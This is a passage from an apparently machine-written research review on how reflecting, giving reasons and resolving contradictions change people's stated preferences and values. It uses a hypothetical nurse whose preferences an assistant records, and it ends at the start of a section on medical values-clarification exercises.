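The effect of giving reasons also depends on the object. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a can opener. There are only a few plausible reasons for liking one, and they are probably the real ones, so explaining the preference is unlikely to change it. Even a wrong reason won't change a preference if it agrees with how the person already feels. Someone who says they like a painting for its colors will go on liking it, even if the colors aren't why they like it.

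Asking people how they feel also seems safer than asking them to explain why. Wilson and colleagues cite evidence that focusing on feelings without trying to explain them does not disrupt attitudes in the same way. This focus can even strengthen the feeling. The assistant could ask the nurse to picture an ordinary Tuesday night shift and notice how she feels about it, without asking her to explain the feeling.

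More practice at giving reasons may not help. People in these experiments thought about their reasons only briefly, and Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that a longer, deeper analysis might have worked better. But when they had people analyze their reasons on four separate occasions, attitudes changed about as much as when people did it once.

Whether a change in preference is bad depends on how good the preference was to begin with. Wilson and colleagues assume that people left to themselves often choose in ways that satisfy them, but they accept that some reactions are worth changing, such as racial prejudice or a fear of public speaking. Writing reasons could also help the nurse if it led her to check what overtime pays after tax.

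### Less consistent answers

Writing reasons pushed the women toward the humorous posters on average. It could also make people's answers noisier.

*Reasoning and the weighting of attributes in attitude judgments* (Levine, Halberstadt and Goldstone, 1996) estimated how much weight people gave to each feature of a face when rating it. In the first study, people rated how much they liked 64 cartoon faces that varied in six features, such as whether the nose was straight or crooked. In the second, they rated 60 yearbook photographs that varied along six dimensions. Half the people thought about their reasons before rating each face. Each person rated enough faces for the researchers to infer the weights from the ratings. People who thought about their reasons used more variable and inconsistent weights than the others.

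Weighing the features of a choice inconsistently is a different fault from weighing them badly. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009), in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, imagine someone who judges apartments only by the number of electrical sockets in the kitchen. This is a poor way to choose an apartment, but it produces the same answer every time. The face studies didn't test whether people contradict themselves when they judge the same thing twice, so Nordgren and Dijksterhuis ran five experiments to find out.

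In the first four experiments, the researchers told some people to think very hard about each item and find clear reasons for their opinion, and told others to trust their first impression. Everyone rated the items by marking an unnumbered line, scored from −25 to 25, and rated them again about 50 minutes later (40 in the jellybean experiment). The inconsistency score is the average size of the change between a person's two ratings of an item, on a scale from 0 to 50. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if deliberation had no effect.

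| What people rated | People | Inconsistency, deliberating | Inconsistency, first impression | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ideograms | 32 | 7.85 | 5.83 | .05 |
| Paintings | 73 | 3.82 | 3.09 | .05 |
| Jellybean flavors | 60 | 4.72 | 3.19 | .03 |
| Apartments with nine features | 90 | 6.60 | 5.18 | .04 |
| Apartments with three features | the same 90 | 4.54 | 4.91 | not significant |

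Where deliberation made a difference, it made answers roughly a quarter to a half less consistent. In the jellybean experiment, a third group received no instructions about how to think. Its score of 3.44 was close to the first-impression group's, so deliberating seems to have made people less consistent than they normally are. In the painting experiment, people who deliberated were no better at telling whether a work came from the Museum of Modern Art in New York or the Museum of Bad Art in Boston.

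In the fifth experiment, all 93 participants deliberated about ideograms. Inconsistency was 5.61 for those who considered only symmetry, 6.83 for those who deliberated freely and 7.25 for those who had to consider five features (p = .03). Together with the apartment results, this suggests that deliberation increases inconsistency more when there are more things to weigh.

I would not rely much on these results. In the first session, deliberation lasted an average of 4.6 seconds per ideogram and 3.9 seconds per painting, compared with 2.4 and 2.3 seconds for first impressions. We can learn little from that about a nurse who thinks about her working hours for twenty minutes. People who deliberated about the paintings took only 2.3 seconds the second time, so some of their inconsistency may come from comparing a fairly careful answer with a hasty one.

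The p-values are another reason for caution. The one for the paintings, calculated from the figures in the paper, is about .055, just above the usual cutoff of .05. The test of whether complexity mattered for the apartments gave .06. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect will give a p-value below .01 about 59% of the time. None of these five experiments did, which would happen only about once in 85 tries if each had that 80% chance. The effect could still be real, but the experiments were probably too small to measure it well, and it may be smaller than they suggest.

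Participants were told to deliberate both times, so the scores measure how well one deliberated answer matches another. An assistant needs to know whether people who deliberated once would give similar answers when asked again a month later without that instruction, and nobody tested this.

### The claim that people choose better without thinking

Dijksterhuis had already made a much bolder claim, that people make complex decisions best when they stop thinking about them and leave them to the unconscious. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2006, people read about four fictional cars, one feature at a time. The best car had nine good features out of twelve, two had six and the worst had three. Some people then thought about the cars for four minutes, while others spent the time solving anagrams. Of those who solved anagrams, 60% chose the best car, compared with 25% of those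 who thought about the cars, which is what guessing would give.

Other laboratories had trouble repeating this. *Methodological pitfalls of the Unconscious Thought paradigm* (Waroquier, Marchiori and colleagues, 2009) found no benefit from distraction in three attempts. In one of the experiments, 101 people judged four candidates for an engineering job. People given time to think ranked the candidates slightly more accurately than those who were distracted, with an average correlation of about 0.64 with the correct order, compared with 0.43. This difference was borderline too (p = .051). The paper also criticizes the original task for counting every feature equally when people did not consider them equally important.

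In *The unconscious thought advantage*, Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012) counted 55 published experiments comparing choices made after distraction with choices made after conscious thought. Distraction did better in 25, conscious thought did better in four, and 26 found no significant difference. Dijksterhuis and his colleagues had pooled published and unpublished data in a meta-analysis, which found a small average benefit from distraction (an effect size of 0.219) and identified the conditions under which it was largest. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn designed a task that met all of those conditions and still found no benefit. In their later experiments, the only significant difference favored conscious thought, when the choice was more complex. They also noticed that in all but one of the studies that found a benefit from distraction, the people who thought consciously had done no better than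 chance, so distraction may have looked good mainly because the conscious thinkers did so badly.

A later Dutch experiment with almost 400 people varied the type of distraction, the time allowed and the complexity of the choice. About 60% chose the best option regardless of how they had to decide, as Newell and Shanks recount in the MIT Press Reader. A meta-analysis found that the evidence for unconscious thought came from relatively small studies. In other experiments, people rated how important each feature was to them. Most chose the option their own ratings favored, whether they had thought about it, been distracted or decided at once.

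The failure of this theory doesn't refute the findings of Wilson and colleagues, who claimed only that writing down reasons can change a preference for the worse and never tested whether distraction helps. It does more to weaken Nordgren and Dijksterhuis's explanation for inconsistency, because they cite the research on unconscious thought to support it.

### How far the evidence reaches

No other team appears to have published a study repeating the jam experiment's procedure with new people. The teaching video describes average correlations near 0.6 and below 0.2, but it is a demonstration and gives no sample size. It is less clear whether anyone has repeated the poster experiment. In 2006, Dijksterhuis and Zeger van Olden published a study in which people also chose posters, but they designed it to test unconscious thought.

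In a related study, Schooler reported in 1990 that people who described a criminal's face in words were worse at recognizing it afterward. Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, repeated the experiment in many laboratories and confirmed the effect, finding drops of 4% and 16% in two versions of the procedure. Putting an impression into words can therefore interfere with it. Unlike identifying a face in a lineup, though, stating a preference may have no right answer.

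It is also unclear how far the findings on jam and cat posters apply to jobs. A person can judge a jam by its taste, but to judge a contract she has to work out what her evenings, savings and commute will be like next year. Roy Baumeister, Kathleen Vohs and E. J. Masicampo argue, in another commentary on Newell and Shanks, that conscious thought is especially useful for this kind of comparison. They base this on a review of experiments in which conscious thoughts changed behavior. Of Wilson's studies, the course experiment is closest to the nurse's situation because students registered for real courses. The evidence against writing down reasons was weaker in that experiment than in the jam study.

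A good replication of the poster experiment would be fairly cheap. The original difference in satisfaction was about 0.7 standard deviations, but first estimates from small studies are often too high. A researcher would need about 120 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference half that size. Asking participants to rate all five posters again a few weeks later would show directly whether their original taste had come back.

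## Asking people why they hold their values

Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, proposed that people have few arguments for their values, even though values matter more to them than their taste in posters and they appeal to values when they argue. A truism is a belief that nearly everyone in a culture shares and hardly anyone questions, so people rarely need arguments for it. If equality, honesty and helpfulness are truisms, a nurse can be devoted to all three and still have little to say when an assistant asks her why she values them.

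### Beliefs that nobody argues about

The idea comes from the psychologist William McGuire, who in the 1960s studied beliefs such as "people should brush their teeth every day." People agreed strongly with these beliefs but often couldn't justify them, and a paragraph or two of opposing arguments could change their minds. Gregory Maio describes this work in *Values with Greg Maio*, an interview on the podcast Opinion Science.

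Maio thought values might be harder to change because people are so attached to them. He wrote a couple of pages attacking equality and gave them to one group of participants but not another. Speaking from memory many years later, he estimated that the message changed ratings of equality by roughly 30 to 50%, though he had expected a small change at most.

People can hold a value deeply without having arguments for it. *The Use of Social Values* (Frost, 2006) explains that, in Maio and Olson's view, a value's importance comes from strong feelings about it and memories of acting on it. A nurse who once stayed two hours after her shift with a dying patient doesn't need an argument to value helpfulness. Children also learn values in an all-or-nothing form, such as "be honest", so they rarely discuss how much honesty is enough.

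### Writing down reasons for a value

Maio and Olson used reasons analysis, the method of the jam and poster experiments, to test whether people lack arguments for their values. People who already have arguments for a value can repeat them, so being asked for reasons should mainly change the ratings of people who have none.

*Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) describes the three experiments. In the first, 77 students rated "self-transcendence" values, which concern the welfare of others. Some then wrote why these values were important or unimportant to them, while others wrote why they liked or disliked various drinks. When everyone rated the values again, the students who had written about their values had changed their ratings.

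Russo and colleagues report that the ratings went up, whereas Maio and Olson's summary mentions only that they changed. If nearly everyone's ratings rose, writing about equality may have persuaded people to value it more. But if some rose and others fell, the average change would understate how much the task had shifted individual ratings.

In the second experiment, some of the 138 students received arguments supporting the values before they wrote their reasons. Only the students who received no arguments changed their ratings. This is better evidence for the truism hypothesis than the first experiment, because it varies the supposed cause. But the arguments may have steadied the ratings only because they were fresh in the students' minds. Someone who has just read several arguments for equality will probably think of them when asked for reasons, and they will support the high rating she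 has already given. An assistant could steady a nurse's answer in the same way by giving her one-sided arguments, without bringing her any closer to knowing what she wants.

The third experiment tested 144 students and found the effect in people with different personalities, including those who were more or less dogmatic. It also checked whether the value ratings predicted related attitudes, as someone's rating of equality might predict their view of affirmative action. After reasons analysis, the ratings predicted these attitudes less well, but only among high self-monitors, who pay close attention to how they come across and adjust what they say and do to suit the company. Perhaps they wrote the reasons that would sound best to an experimenter, then rated the values to match. But this finding comes from only part of a fairly small sample, and it could also mean that their values had really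 changed and their attitudes had not yet changed with them.

All three experiments used self-transcendence values, which almost everyone endorses. Mark Bernard, Maio and James Olson tested other kinds in 2003, and Frost cites their results as evidence that both personal and societal values are truisms. Still, Russo and colleagues expect reasoning to change a value less when fewer people share it, because people have had more cause to think critically about it. Bardi and Goodwin, in *The Dual Route to Value Change*, add that values didn't change when people already had established arguments for them. Someone who has argued for years about whether ambition is a virtue, for example, will probably rate it much the same after explaining their view.

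Practice at defending a value can also protect it. In a separate 2003 paper, Bernard, Maio and Olson had 75 students write reasons for or against equality before reading an essay that attacked it. Both groups of writers then rated equality as more important than a comparison group did, by 0.57 standard deviations. In a second experiment with 70 students, reading a list of reasons beforehand also helped protect the value.

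People can doubt a value without rating it lower. Kevin Blankenship and Duane Wegener asked 57 students to recall a time when they had felt either confident or doubtful about the value of freedom. The two groups rated freedom equally favorably but differed in how confident they were in their ratings. A designer who wants to know whether reflection has unsettled someone should therefore ask about confidence separately.

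### Other ways to move a rating

Milton Rokeach, a founder of research on values, developed a method called self-confrontation. People get feedback suggesting that one of their values fits poorly with their view of themselves as moral or competent, which leaves them dissatisfied. They can relieve that dissatisfaction by changing their priorities.

In *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009) used a version of this with 175 students at Cardiff University. Each student ranked 16 values and then saw an invented ranking, presented as the average of their fellow students, with four values of one kind at the top. The students compared the two lists, read a flattering description of people with those priorities and explained in writing why their peers held them. Most just paraphrased the description. They then ranked 16 different values. A comparison group had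 done a memory task instead of the comparing, reading and writing.

These are the results for students whose peers supposedly put self-transcendence first. The numbers are average changes in rank, and a positive number means the values became more important.

| Kind of value | Self-confrontation | Comparison group | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence, such as honesty | 2.34 | −0.06 | 2.40 |
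| Self-enhancement, such as wealth | −2.60 | −0.25 | −2.35 |
| Openness, such as creativity | −0.13 | 0.18 | −0.31 |
| Conservation, such as obedience | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

When some values rise in a ranking, others have to fall, but nearly all of the fall was in self-enhancement values, which Schwartz's theory places opposite self-transcendence. The small changes in the other two kinds were not statistically significant. The second list also contained none of the values on the first, so the students can't have been copying the invented ranking item by item. If an assistant talks with the nurse about what she owes her patients, she may give less weight to money even though neither of them mentioned it.

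Priming brings a value to mind without arguing for it. In another of Maio and colleagues' experiments, students who encountered words about achievement did better at a puzzle and helped the experimenter less, while words about benevolence had the opposite effects. These results need caution because many well-known priming effects on behavior have failed to replicate. They also concern what people did rather than how they rated their values. Other studies measured ratings. In one described by Russo and colleagues, 179 students in China looked at ten pictures of either Western or Chinese culture. Western pictures raised the importance of self-focused values by 0.40 standard deviations, and Chinese pictures raised that of socially focused values by 0.43.

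Other prompts in their review look even less like attempts to change people's values. German teenagers who watched scenes from the film *Into the Wild* rated universalism, the concern for all people and for nature, as more important than they had a week earlier. People who thought about their own death rated benevolence higher, which is relevant when a reflection step concerns end-of-life care. People also gave a value more importance when a text presented it as part of human nature than when a text called it a product of society.

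In a third method, people argue for a value themselves. Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014), in *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others*, tested a 30-minute session on 142 students in three experiments. The students read evidence about the benefits of focusing on others, ticked off helpful things they had done and described a time when they had helped someone. They then wrote an essay to convince a panel of reviewers that benevolence matters. The comparison group did similar exercises about how flexible personality is. The session increased the importance students placed on benevolence in both the United States and Israel, and made students more willing to volunteer.

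In their third experiment, with 29 students in each group, Russo and colleagues could still detect the increase four weeks later. It was 0.43 standard deviations, compared with 0.53 right after the session in the first experiment. We can't calculate how much of the shift lasted from these figures, because they come from different people and the four-week group gave no ratings right after the session. The session also promoted a single value. A more neutral set of questions might have a weaker effect, or one that fades sooner.

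Lasting effects are hard to judge because so few researchers have looked for them. Of the 25 experiments that Russo and colleagues reviewed, only two measured values weeks or months later. In one of them, a Japanese study by Hirose, people imagined how they would feel if they achieved each of their values. The values became more important to them immediately afterward, but three months later the increase remained for only three: protecting the environment, social justice and social order. Russo and colleagues suspect that Japanese politics at the time may have helped keep the last two high. They also warn that journals may not have published experiments that failed, and that most participants were students.

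### How much values change on their own

Without any intervention, values change slowly. Bardi, Lee and colleagues report in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* that when people with no particular life changes rate their values twice, the two ratings correlate at about 0.90 over a month and 0.60 over two years. If ratings follow a bell curve, then of two people picked at random, the one who rates security higher today will still rate it higher a month from now about 86% of the time, and two years from now about 70% of the time.

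These correlations measure how people rank relative to each other, so they would stay high even if everyone came to value security more at the same time, as can happen after a shock. Finnish students rated security higher after the September 11, 2001 attacks, but their ratings later returned to the earlier level.

Bardi and colleagues also found that people whose lives changed more had larger changes in their values. But *A Systematic Literature Review of Longitudinal Studies Assessing Schwartz's Value Orientations*, which covers 25 samples of adults, found that values were moderately to highly stable through potentially life-changing transitions. The changes were small and rarely followed a consistent pattern.

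This stability suggests that most effects of brief prompts wear off. Suppose that once a month something like a film permanently moved each person's rating by 0.4 standard deviations, up or down at random. After two years the correlation with the original ratings would be about 0.45, even if people's answers contained no noise. With one such event a week, it would be 0.24. The actual correlation is 0.60, even though people come across films, pictures and arguments far more often than once a month.

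Bardi and Goodwin explain the fading by comparing values to habits of interpretation. A single challenge may change a rating, but people don't constantly think about their values, so the old habits soon return. For a change to last, something usually has to challenge the value repeatedly in the same direction. They think one long discussion could also be enough if it connects the value to many situations in a person's life. On their account, an assistant that asks the nurse the same slanted questions every month could produce a lasting change that a single session would not.

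The nurse's own forecast is a poor substitute for asking her again. In *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020) found that people see their values as changing over their lives. But students in their first study expected concern for others and for personal success to both keep rising, although the two usually move in opposite directions. Foad and colleagues also cite research in which people reported more change in their values over the past ten years than they predicted for the next ten.

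### Unexamined values or temporary answers

A changed rating could mean that reflection led someone to examine a value for the first time and revise it, or that the task produced a temporary answer.

The idea that people had never examined their values fits both the effect of supporting arguments and the protection that comes from thinking about a value before someone attacks it. There is also evidence that reasons can strengthen a commitment. In *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior*, Maio, Olson and colleagues (2001) found that people acted on a value more when they thought of reasons for it than when they just had it in mind. If writing reasons only disturbed people's answers, it should not bring their behavior closer to their values.

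Several other results also suggest that the changes are temporary. The high self-monitors' new ratings matched their attitudes less well, most of the increases in the Japanese study had disappeared after three months, and a film can change ratings without giving anyone a reason to reconsider. Frost also describes Clive Seligman and Albert Katz's proposal that people form their value priorities anew for each issue. In support, Seligman and Katz found that people rated values such as the sanctity of life differently when thinking about abortion than when thinking about capital punishment.

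The two explanations are compatible. People may never have examined a value, and for that reason give an answer that depends on whichever arguments come to mind that day. After a single short session, it seems safer to assume that the new answer is temporary. That assumption is less safe for low self-monitors, whose new ratings showed no such loss, and for people who keep using the reasons they found. Maio and Olson didn't ask the students again weeks later, so their experiments can't show whether the new ratings lasted.

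Some philosophers would object to treating the earlier rating as the standard. In *The Epistemic Benefits of Reason Giving*, Bortolotti discusses Richard Moran's view that people gain authority over their attitudes by forming or defending them for what they take to be their best reasons. On this view, a nurse who thinks about why job security matters and lowers her rating has made up her mind, and the new rating is hers because she can defend it with reasons. But Bortolotti notes that the attitudes people report after such deliberation often fit neither their earlier attitudes nor their later behavior. If the nurse lowers her rating on Monday but turns down a better, less secure job on Friday, her reasoning has not yet changed her behavior.

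## Starting from concrete choices and pointing out contradictions

Asking the nurse why she wants something can lead her to give the reasons that are easiest to write down. An assistant could instead show her real job advertisements and ask which jobs she would take, before asking the general question about income and free time. It could also point out answers that contradict each other and let her revise them.

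### Choosing first and describing later

Product designers, like the assistant, must predict what people will want later from what they say now. In *Self-Reflection and Articulated Consumer Preferences*, Hauser, Dong and Ding (2014) compared three ways of asking people what they want. In conjoint analysis, people choose among whole products, and researchers infer from the choices how much each feature matters. Casemap is a structured questionnaire that covers the features separately. In the unstructured method, people describe what they want in their own words, as they might in an e-mail teaching an agent to shop for them.

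Everyone used all three methods, but in different orders. The cars involved 53 features and the phones 22, so choosing among them was about as complicated as real shopping. The incentives gave people a reason to answer truthfully. One to three weeks later, people said which cars or phones they would consider, and the researchers checked how well the earlier answers had predicted this.

People described their preferences more accurately after they had worked through challenging, realistic decisions. Describing their preferences too early made people worse at saying what they wanted, even after they had made those decisions. Perhaps someone who has written that safety comes first keeps repeating it after choosing the cheaper, less safe car five times in a row.

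But everyone had completed all three tasks before the later check, so the tasks may have created some of the preferences they seemed to predict. People can also compare cars and phones feature by feature, which is harder to do with ways of spending their evenings over a year.

This interference makes a shift harder to measure. The assistant asked the nurse for a rating before she reflected, and giving it may have made her second rating worse. A researcher can check for this by skipping the first rating for a randomly chosen half of the nurses. Randomly assigning nurses to the reflection and comparison groups makes the groups similar at the start, so the researcher can still estimate the shift from the difference between their later ratings, though less precisely.

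### What makes choices contradict each other

To find contradictions, a researcher needs a rule about which choices are consistent with each other. Economists call such a rule an axiom. The most familiar is transitivity, which requires someone who chooses A over B and B over C to also choose A over C.

Suppose the nurse chooses a clinic job over a ward job because her evenings would be free. She chooses the ward over agency work because she likes the team, and agency work over the clinic because it pays more. Each choice makes sense by itself, but together they leave the assistant with no favorite to store, because she would turn down every job for one of the others. She can remove the contradiction by reversing any one of her answers, and which one she reverses determines whether she ends up preferring the clinic, the ward or the agency. Pointing out the contradiction therefore gives her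 a reason to change an answer but doesn't help her decide which one.

The independence axiom is less obvious. Suppose people choose between $10 for certain and an 80% chance of $13.50. Now suppose they can play for either prize only if they first win a draw with a 25% chance of success. The choice becomes a 25% chance of $10 or a 20% chance of $13.50, since a quarter of 80% is 20%. The draw affects both options equally, so anyone who chose the certain $10 should still prefer the $10 option. But many people choose the $10 when it is certain and the $13.50 when both prizes are unlikely.

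### Showing people their conflicting answers

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investments that would determine how much they could spend each year after age 65. The students faced the same choices in several formats, such as a diagram with two stages of chance and one that showed only the final odds. In one case, 25% chose a particular plan in the two-stage format, and 43% chose it when they saw only the final odds.

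When a student's answers conflicted, the survey showed both on one screen and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. The student could change one answer, both or neither. A student with circular preferences could rank the options or tick a box to refuse.

The researchers invited some of the students back for a second session two to four weeks later, and 237 came. Across both sessions, these students resolved conflicts between formats 46% of the time and circular preferences 73% of the time. Conflicts fell from 22.4% of the possible cases at the start to 8.4% at the end of the second session, and circular preferences fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

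The answers became more consistent without clearly moving in one direction. Using a statistical model of the choices, Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the variance of random error fell by about 70%, while the average attitude to risk showed no clear change. The students chose the riskier options slightly more often as they revised, possibly because most of them had preferred those options all along and were now making fewer mistakes. That explanation depends on the model being right.

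One kind of conflict didn't decline. Some students chose differently between two later investments depending on whether they had turned down a safe plan earlier. They did this in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. This may be because the safe plan they had given up really mattered to them.

The students' explanations suggest that the procedure did more than correct mistakes. When they revised choices that had conflicted between formats, they said 46% of the time that they had made a mistake at first, but 38% of the time they picked "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want." Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the axioms because they think the questions helped students understand their preferences better. But we would also expect the second answer from students whose preferences the questions had created.

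When students refused to rank a circular set, they said they didn't know what they preferred 46% of the time, and that the options were equally good only 15% of the time.

### Correcting a mistake or pleasing the experimenter

Someone who sees that two of her answers conflict may feel pressure to make them match because she guesses that the experimenter wants her to. To measure this pressure, Benjamin and colleagues asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that already agreed. Students made those answers disagree only 1.9% of the time, so being asked to think again was not enough to make them change. But a student who wants to look consistent has no reason to change answers that already match, so this check cannot rule out pressure to be consistent. The survey's wording may have added to that pressure. Students read that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option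 in another, and the researchers now recommend "and" instead.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether people accept rules for making choices just to please the experimenter or save effort. They asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted to make choices for them, and paid them according to a randomly selected decision. Six of the rules were standard axioms. Under transitivity, for example, someone who chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A instead of C. Another six were "control axioms" that reached the opposite conclusion, so the opposite of transitivity would give the same person C instead of A. Anyone who accepts rules just to please the experimenter or save effort should accept the control axioms too. Participants accepted the standard axioms about 85% of the time and the control axioms about 10%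 of the time.

Next, people chose among lotteries picked to tempt them into breaking the axioms. Those who had accepted an axiom as one they wanted to follow broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, and the difference was not statistically significant. So the assistant has no reason to expect consistent answers from the nurse just because she says she wants to be consistent.

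Finally, people saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the choices they had made. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. When the rule was a standard axiom (468 conflicts), they changed their choices to fit it 47% of the time, dropped it 13% of the time and did nothing 37% of the time. When the rule was the opposite of a standard axiom (124 conflicts), they changed their choices only 20% of the time and dropped the rule 35% of the time.

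The 20% is a rough measure of how often people give in to any rule they have accepted, and it is well below 47%. But someone who wants to look sensible would give in to a sensible rule more readily than to an absurd one, and the control axioms can't detect that. Benjamin and colleagues raise the related objection that stating an axiom as a general rule makes it attractive, while nothing on the screen reminds people why they might want to break it.

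Nielsen and Rehbeck have some evidence that people wanted to revise their choices for their own sake, not just out of politeness. They asked people whether they would rather have the chance to revise or an extra dollar, and 46% preferred the chance to revise for at least one axiom. People who were only being polite would have little reason to give up money to revise.

### Differences between axioms

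The overall figures combine very different results. This table shows how often people changed their choices to fit each standard axiom and its opposite, with the number of conflicts in parentheses:

| Axiom | What it requires | Changed to fit the axiom | Changed to fit its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Make the same choice when the same pair comes up again | 79% (52) | 43% (7) |
| Irrelevant alternatives | Keep preferring A to B when a third option appears or disappears | 78% (63) | 14% (42) |
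| Transitivity | Choose A over C after choosing A over B and B over C | 66% (41) | 0% (22) |
| Branch independence | Ignore a part that both lotteries share, whatever it is | 55% (22) | 25% (8) |
| Independence | Keep the same preference when both lotteries are mixed equally with another | 34% (96) | 24% (29) |
| Dominance | Take the lottery with better odds of beating any given amount | 29% (194) | 44% (16) |

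People accepted dominance more often than any other axiom (90%), but they were the least willing to change their choices to fit it. They changed their choices more often to fit its absurd opposite, although 16 conflicts are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *Reconsidering mistakes*. The original analysis had treated every conflict as independent, even though some people contributed many more than others. After correcting for this, Bayle and colleagues found that people revised more for the real axiom than for its opposite only with irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. They conclude that there is no evidence that people see violations of the other four axioms as mistakes. That conclusion is weak for the consistency axiom. As Bayle and colleagues acknowledge, only about 5% of people had accepted its opposite, so there was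 almost nothing to compare with.

The result for independence is more convincing because Nielsen and Rehbeck tested it again online with 500 people. Participants changed their choices to fit independence 31% of the time, and to fit its opposite just as often. Those who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the axiom (36% compared with 17%), while above-average scorers did each about equally often (27% and 30%). Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that the lower scorers may prefer the axiom more strongly, or may use it to settle choices they found hard. The lower scorers may also have been more willing to defer to a rule on the screen.

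Bayle and colleagues also ran a new preregistered online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. 78% accepted the axiom, but 51% accepted its opposite, a rule that would give them an option they had just passed over, so many of them probably didn't understand what they were accepting. On average, people changed their choices to fit the axiom in 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite. The same measure gives 71% and 17% in the original laboratory data. The effect is real for this axiom, but most of the contradictions remained among online participants.

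One explanation is that some contradictions are harder to see. Transitivity and irrelevant alternatives involve simple comparisons, while independence, branch independence and dominance require people to combine probabilities. If so, the nurse could easily notice that she has ranked three jobs in a circle, but she might not recognize a conflict between her answers about two pension plans even after the assistant explained it. She would then keep her answers because she was confused, and the assistant might conclude that she meant both.

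People also seem to tire of being corrected. In a version of the original experiment where making one's own choices cost $1, people accepted more rules and so faced more conflicts. They left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity to revise for an axiom and 65% at the last. An assistant would do better to show the nurse only the two or three contradictions that affect her shifts.

### People who keep the contradiction

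In 1952, the economist Maurice Allais gave a pair of choices much like the $10 example to Leonard Savage, a statistician who helped found the modern theory of rational choice. Savage's answers conflicted, which broke his own axiom. He thought about them and changed one, and he later wrote that he had corrected an error. Allais thought the first answers were reasonable.

In 1974, Slovic and Tversky tested whose side other people would take. They gave 29 people choices of this kind, showed each person an argument for the answers they had not given and let them choose again. Violating the axiom remained the most common pattern. In a second experiment, people read arguments for both sides before choosing. According to Benjamin and colleagues, most of these participants made choices that obeyed the axiom in Allais's problem, even though participants found the argument against it more convincing.

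The first experiment used hypothetical choices and a tiny group, but *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2024) cites a larger repeat with real payments that gave much the same result. Of its 147 participants, 41% broke the axiom before reading an argument and 41% afterward, but many individuals switched. Among those who had broken the axiom, 53% obeyed it after reading the argument in its favor. Among those who had obeyed it, 36% switched to Allais's pattern after reading the argument for that pattern. Some would have switched anyway, because people's answers to hard choices vary. But if arguments can move people in both directions, a revision after hearing only one side is poor evidence that the first answer was a mistake.

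Herweg and colleagues set out to count deliberate violations as well as mistakes. They presented choices in a way that let people see what they would have missed, such as this one, where one of the four columns comes up at random:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but Lottery 1 gives a 42% chance of €9 and Lottery 2 only 38%, so Lottery 1 is better by the dominance axiom. If the last column comes up, though, someone who took Lottery 1 gets nothing and knows she could have had €30. A person who expects to regret that may take Lottery 2 on purpose. In an earlier experiment with the same structure, 42% of 90 people chose the dominated lottery.

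Everyone in the study by Herweg and colleagues revisited all their choices, whether or not they conflicted with anything. The researchers called a violation a mistake if the person changed the choice and endorsed the axiom, and intentional if the person broke the axiom again and declined to endorse it. People never broke the axiom in about 60% of cases. Another 25% were violations of one of these two kinds, of which roughly 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

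This is nearly the reverse of what Nielsen and Rehbeck found. They looked only at people who had accepted an axiom and then broken it, which leaves out anyone who rejected it from the start. That can't fully explain the difference, because Herweg and colleagues report that their findings hold when they apply Nielsen and Rehbeck's method to their own data. The way Herweg and colleagues displayed the choices may matter, since it made regret easy to imagine. They also let people revise all their choices about an axiom together. But "intentional" may be too strong, because someone who never understood the axiom would also break it twice and decline to endorse it.

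### Asking again weeks later

In the experiments by Nielsen and Rehbeck and by Bayle and colleagues, people revised their choices in the same session, so those experiments can't show whether the new answers lasted. Benjamin and colleagues' second session gives the best evidence on this. When the students returned, they answered every question again before anyone showed them a contradiction.

The average number of circular sets per student fell from 1.1 to 0.1 in the first session but was back up to 0.8 at the start of the second, so only about a third of the improvement remained. Even that third may reflect practice with the task, because there was no comparison group that skipped the procedure. Conflicts between formats also partly returned.

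Benjamin and colleagues also compared students' answers across the two sessions. Students' first answers in each session matched 68.1% of the time, and their revised answers matched 72.2%. Some mismatch is reasonable because most students faced different amounts of money in the second session. Among those who faced the same amounts, first answers matched 72.5% of the time and revised answers 77.7%. In two-way choices, someone who gives her usual answer 84% of the time will match herself about 73% of the time, and someone who gives it 87% of the time will match herself about 77% of the time. So the procedure removed most contradictions within a session but made answers only slightly steadier from one session to the next.

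Even this small gain may overstate the benefit for an assistant. As in Nordgren and Dijksterhuis's experiments, people had reflected before both answers, but in April the nurse won't have just worked through her contradictions. She could rank the clinic first in March and the ward first in April, even if her answers within each month were consistent with each other.

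## Values exercises and planning conversations in medicine

Doctors already record what people value and act on the record later, so medicine offers a practical test of what the assistant would do with the nurse's number. A patient completes a short exercise or has a long conversation, and someone writes down her answer. That answer can then affect whether she has an operation or whether anyone tries to restart her heart.

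### Weighing what matters in a treatment choice

In a values clarification exercise, a patient weighs what matters to her in a treatment choice. Someone choosing between two operations might list the pros and cons of each, rank the side effects, divide a fixed number of points among them, or say how many years of life she would give up to avoid living with one of them. "Values" is used more loosely here than in psychology, for anything that matters to the patient in this decision, including whether she can fit the treatment around her job.

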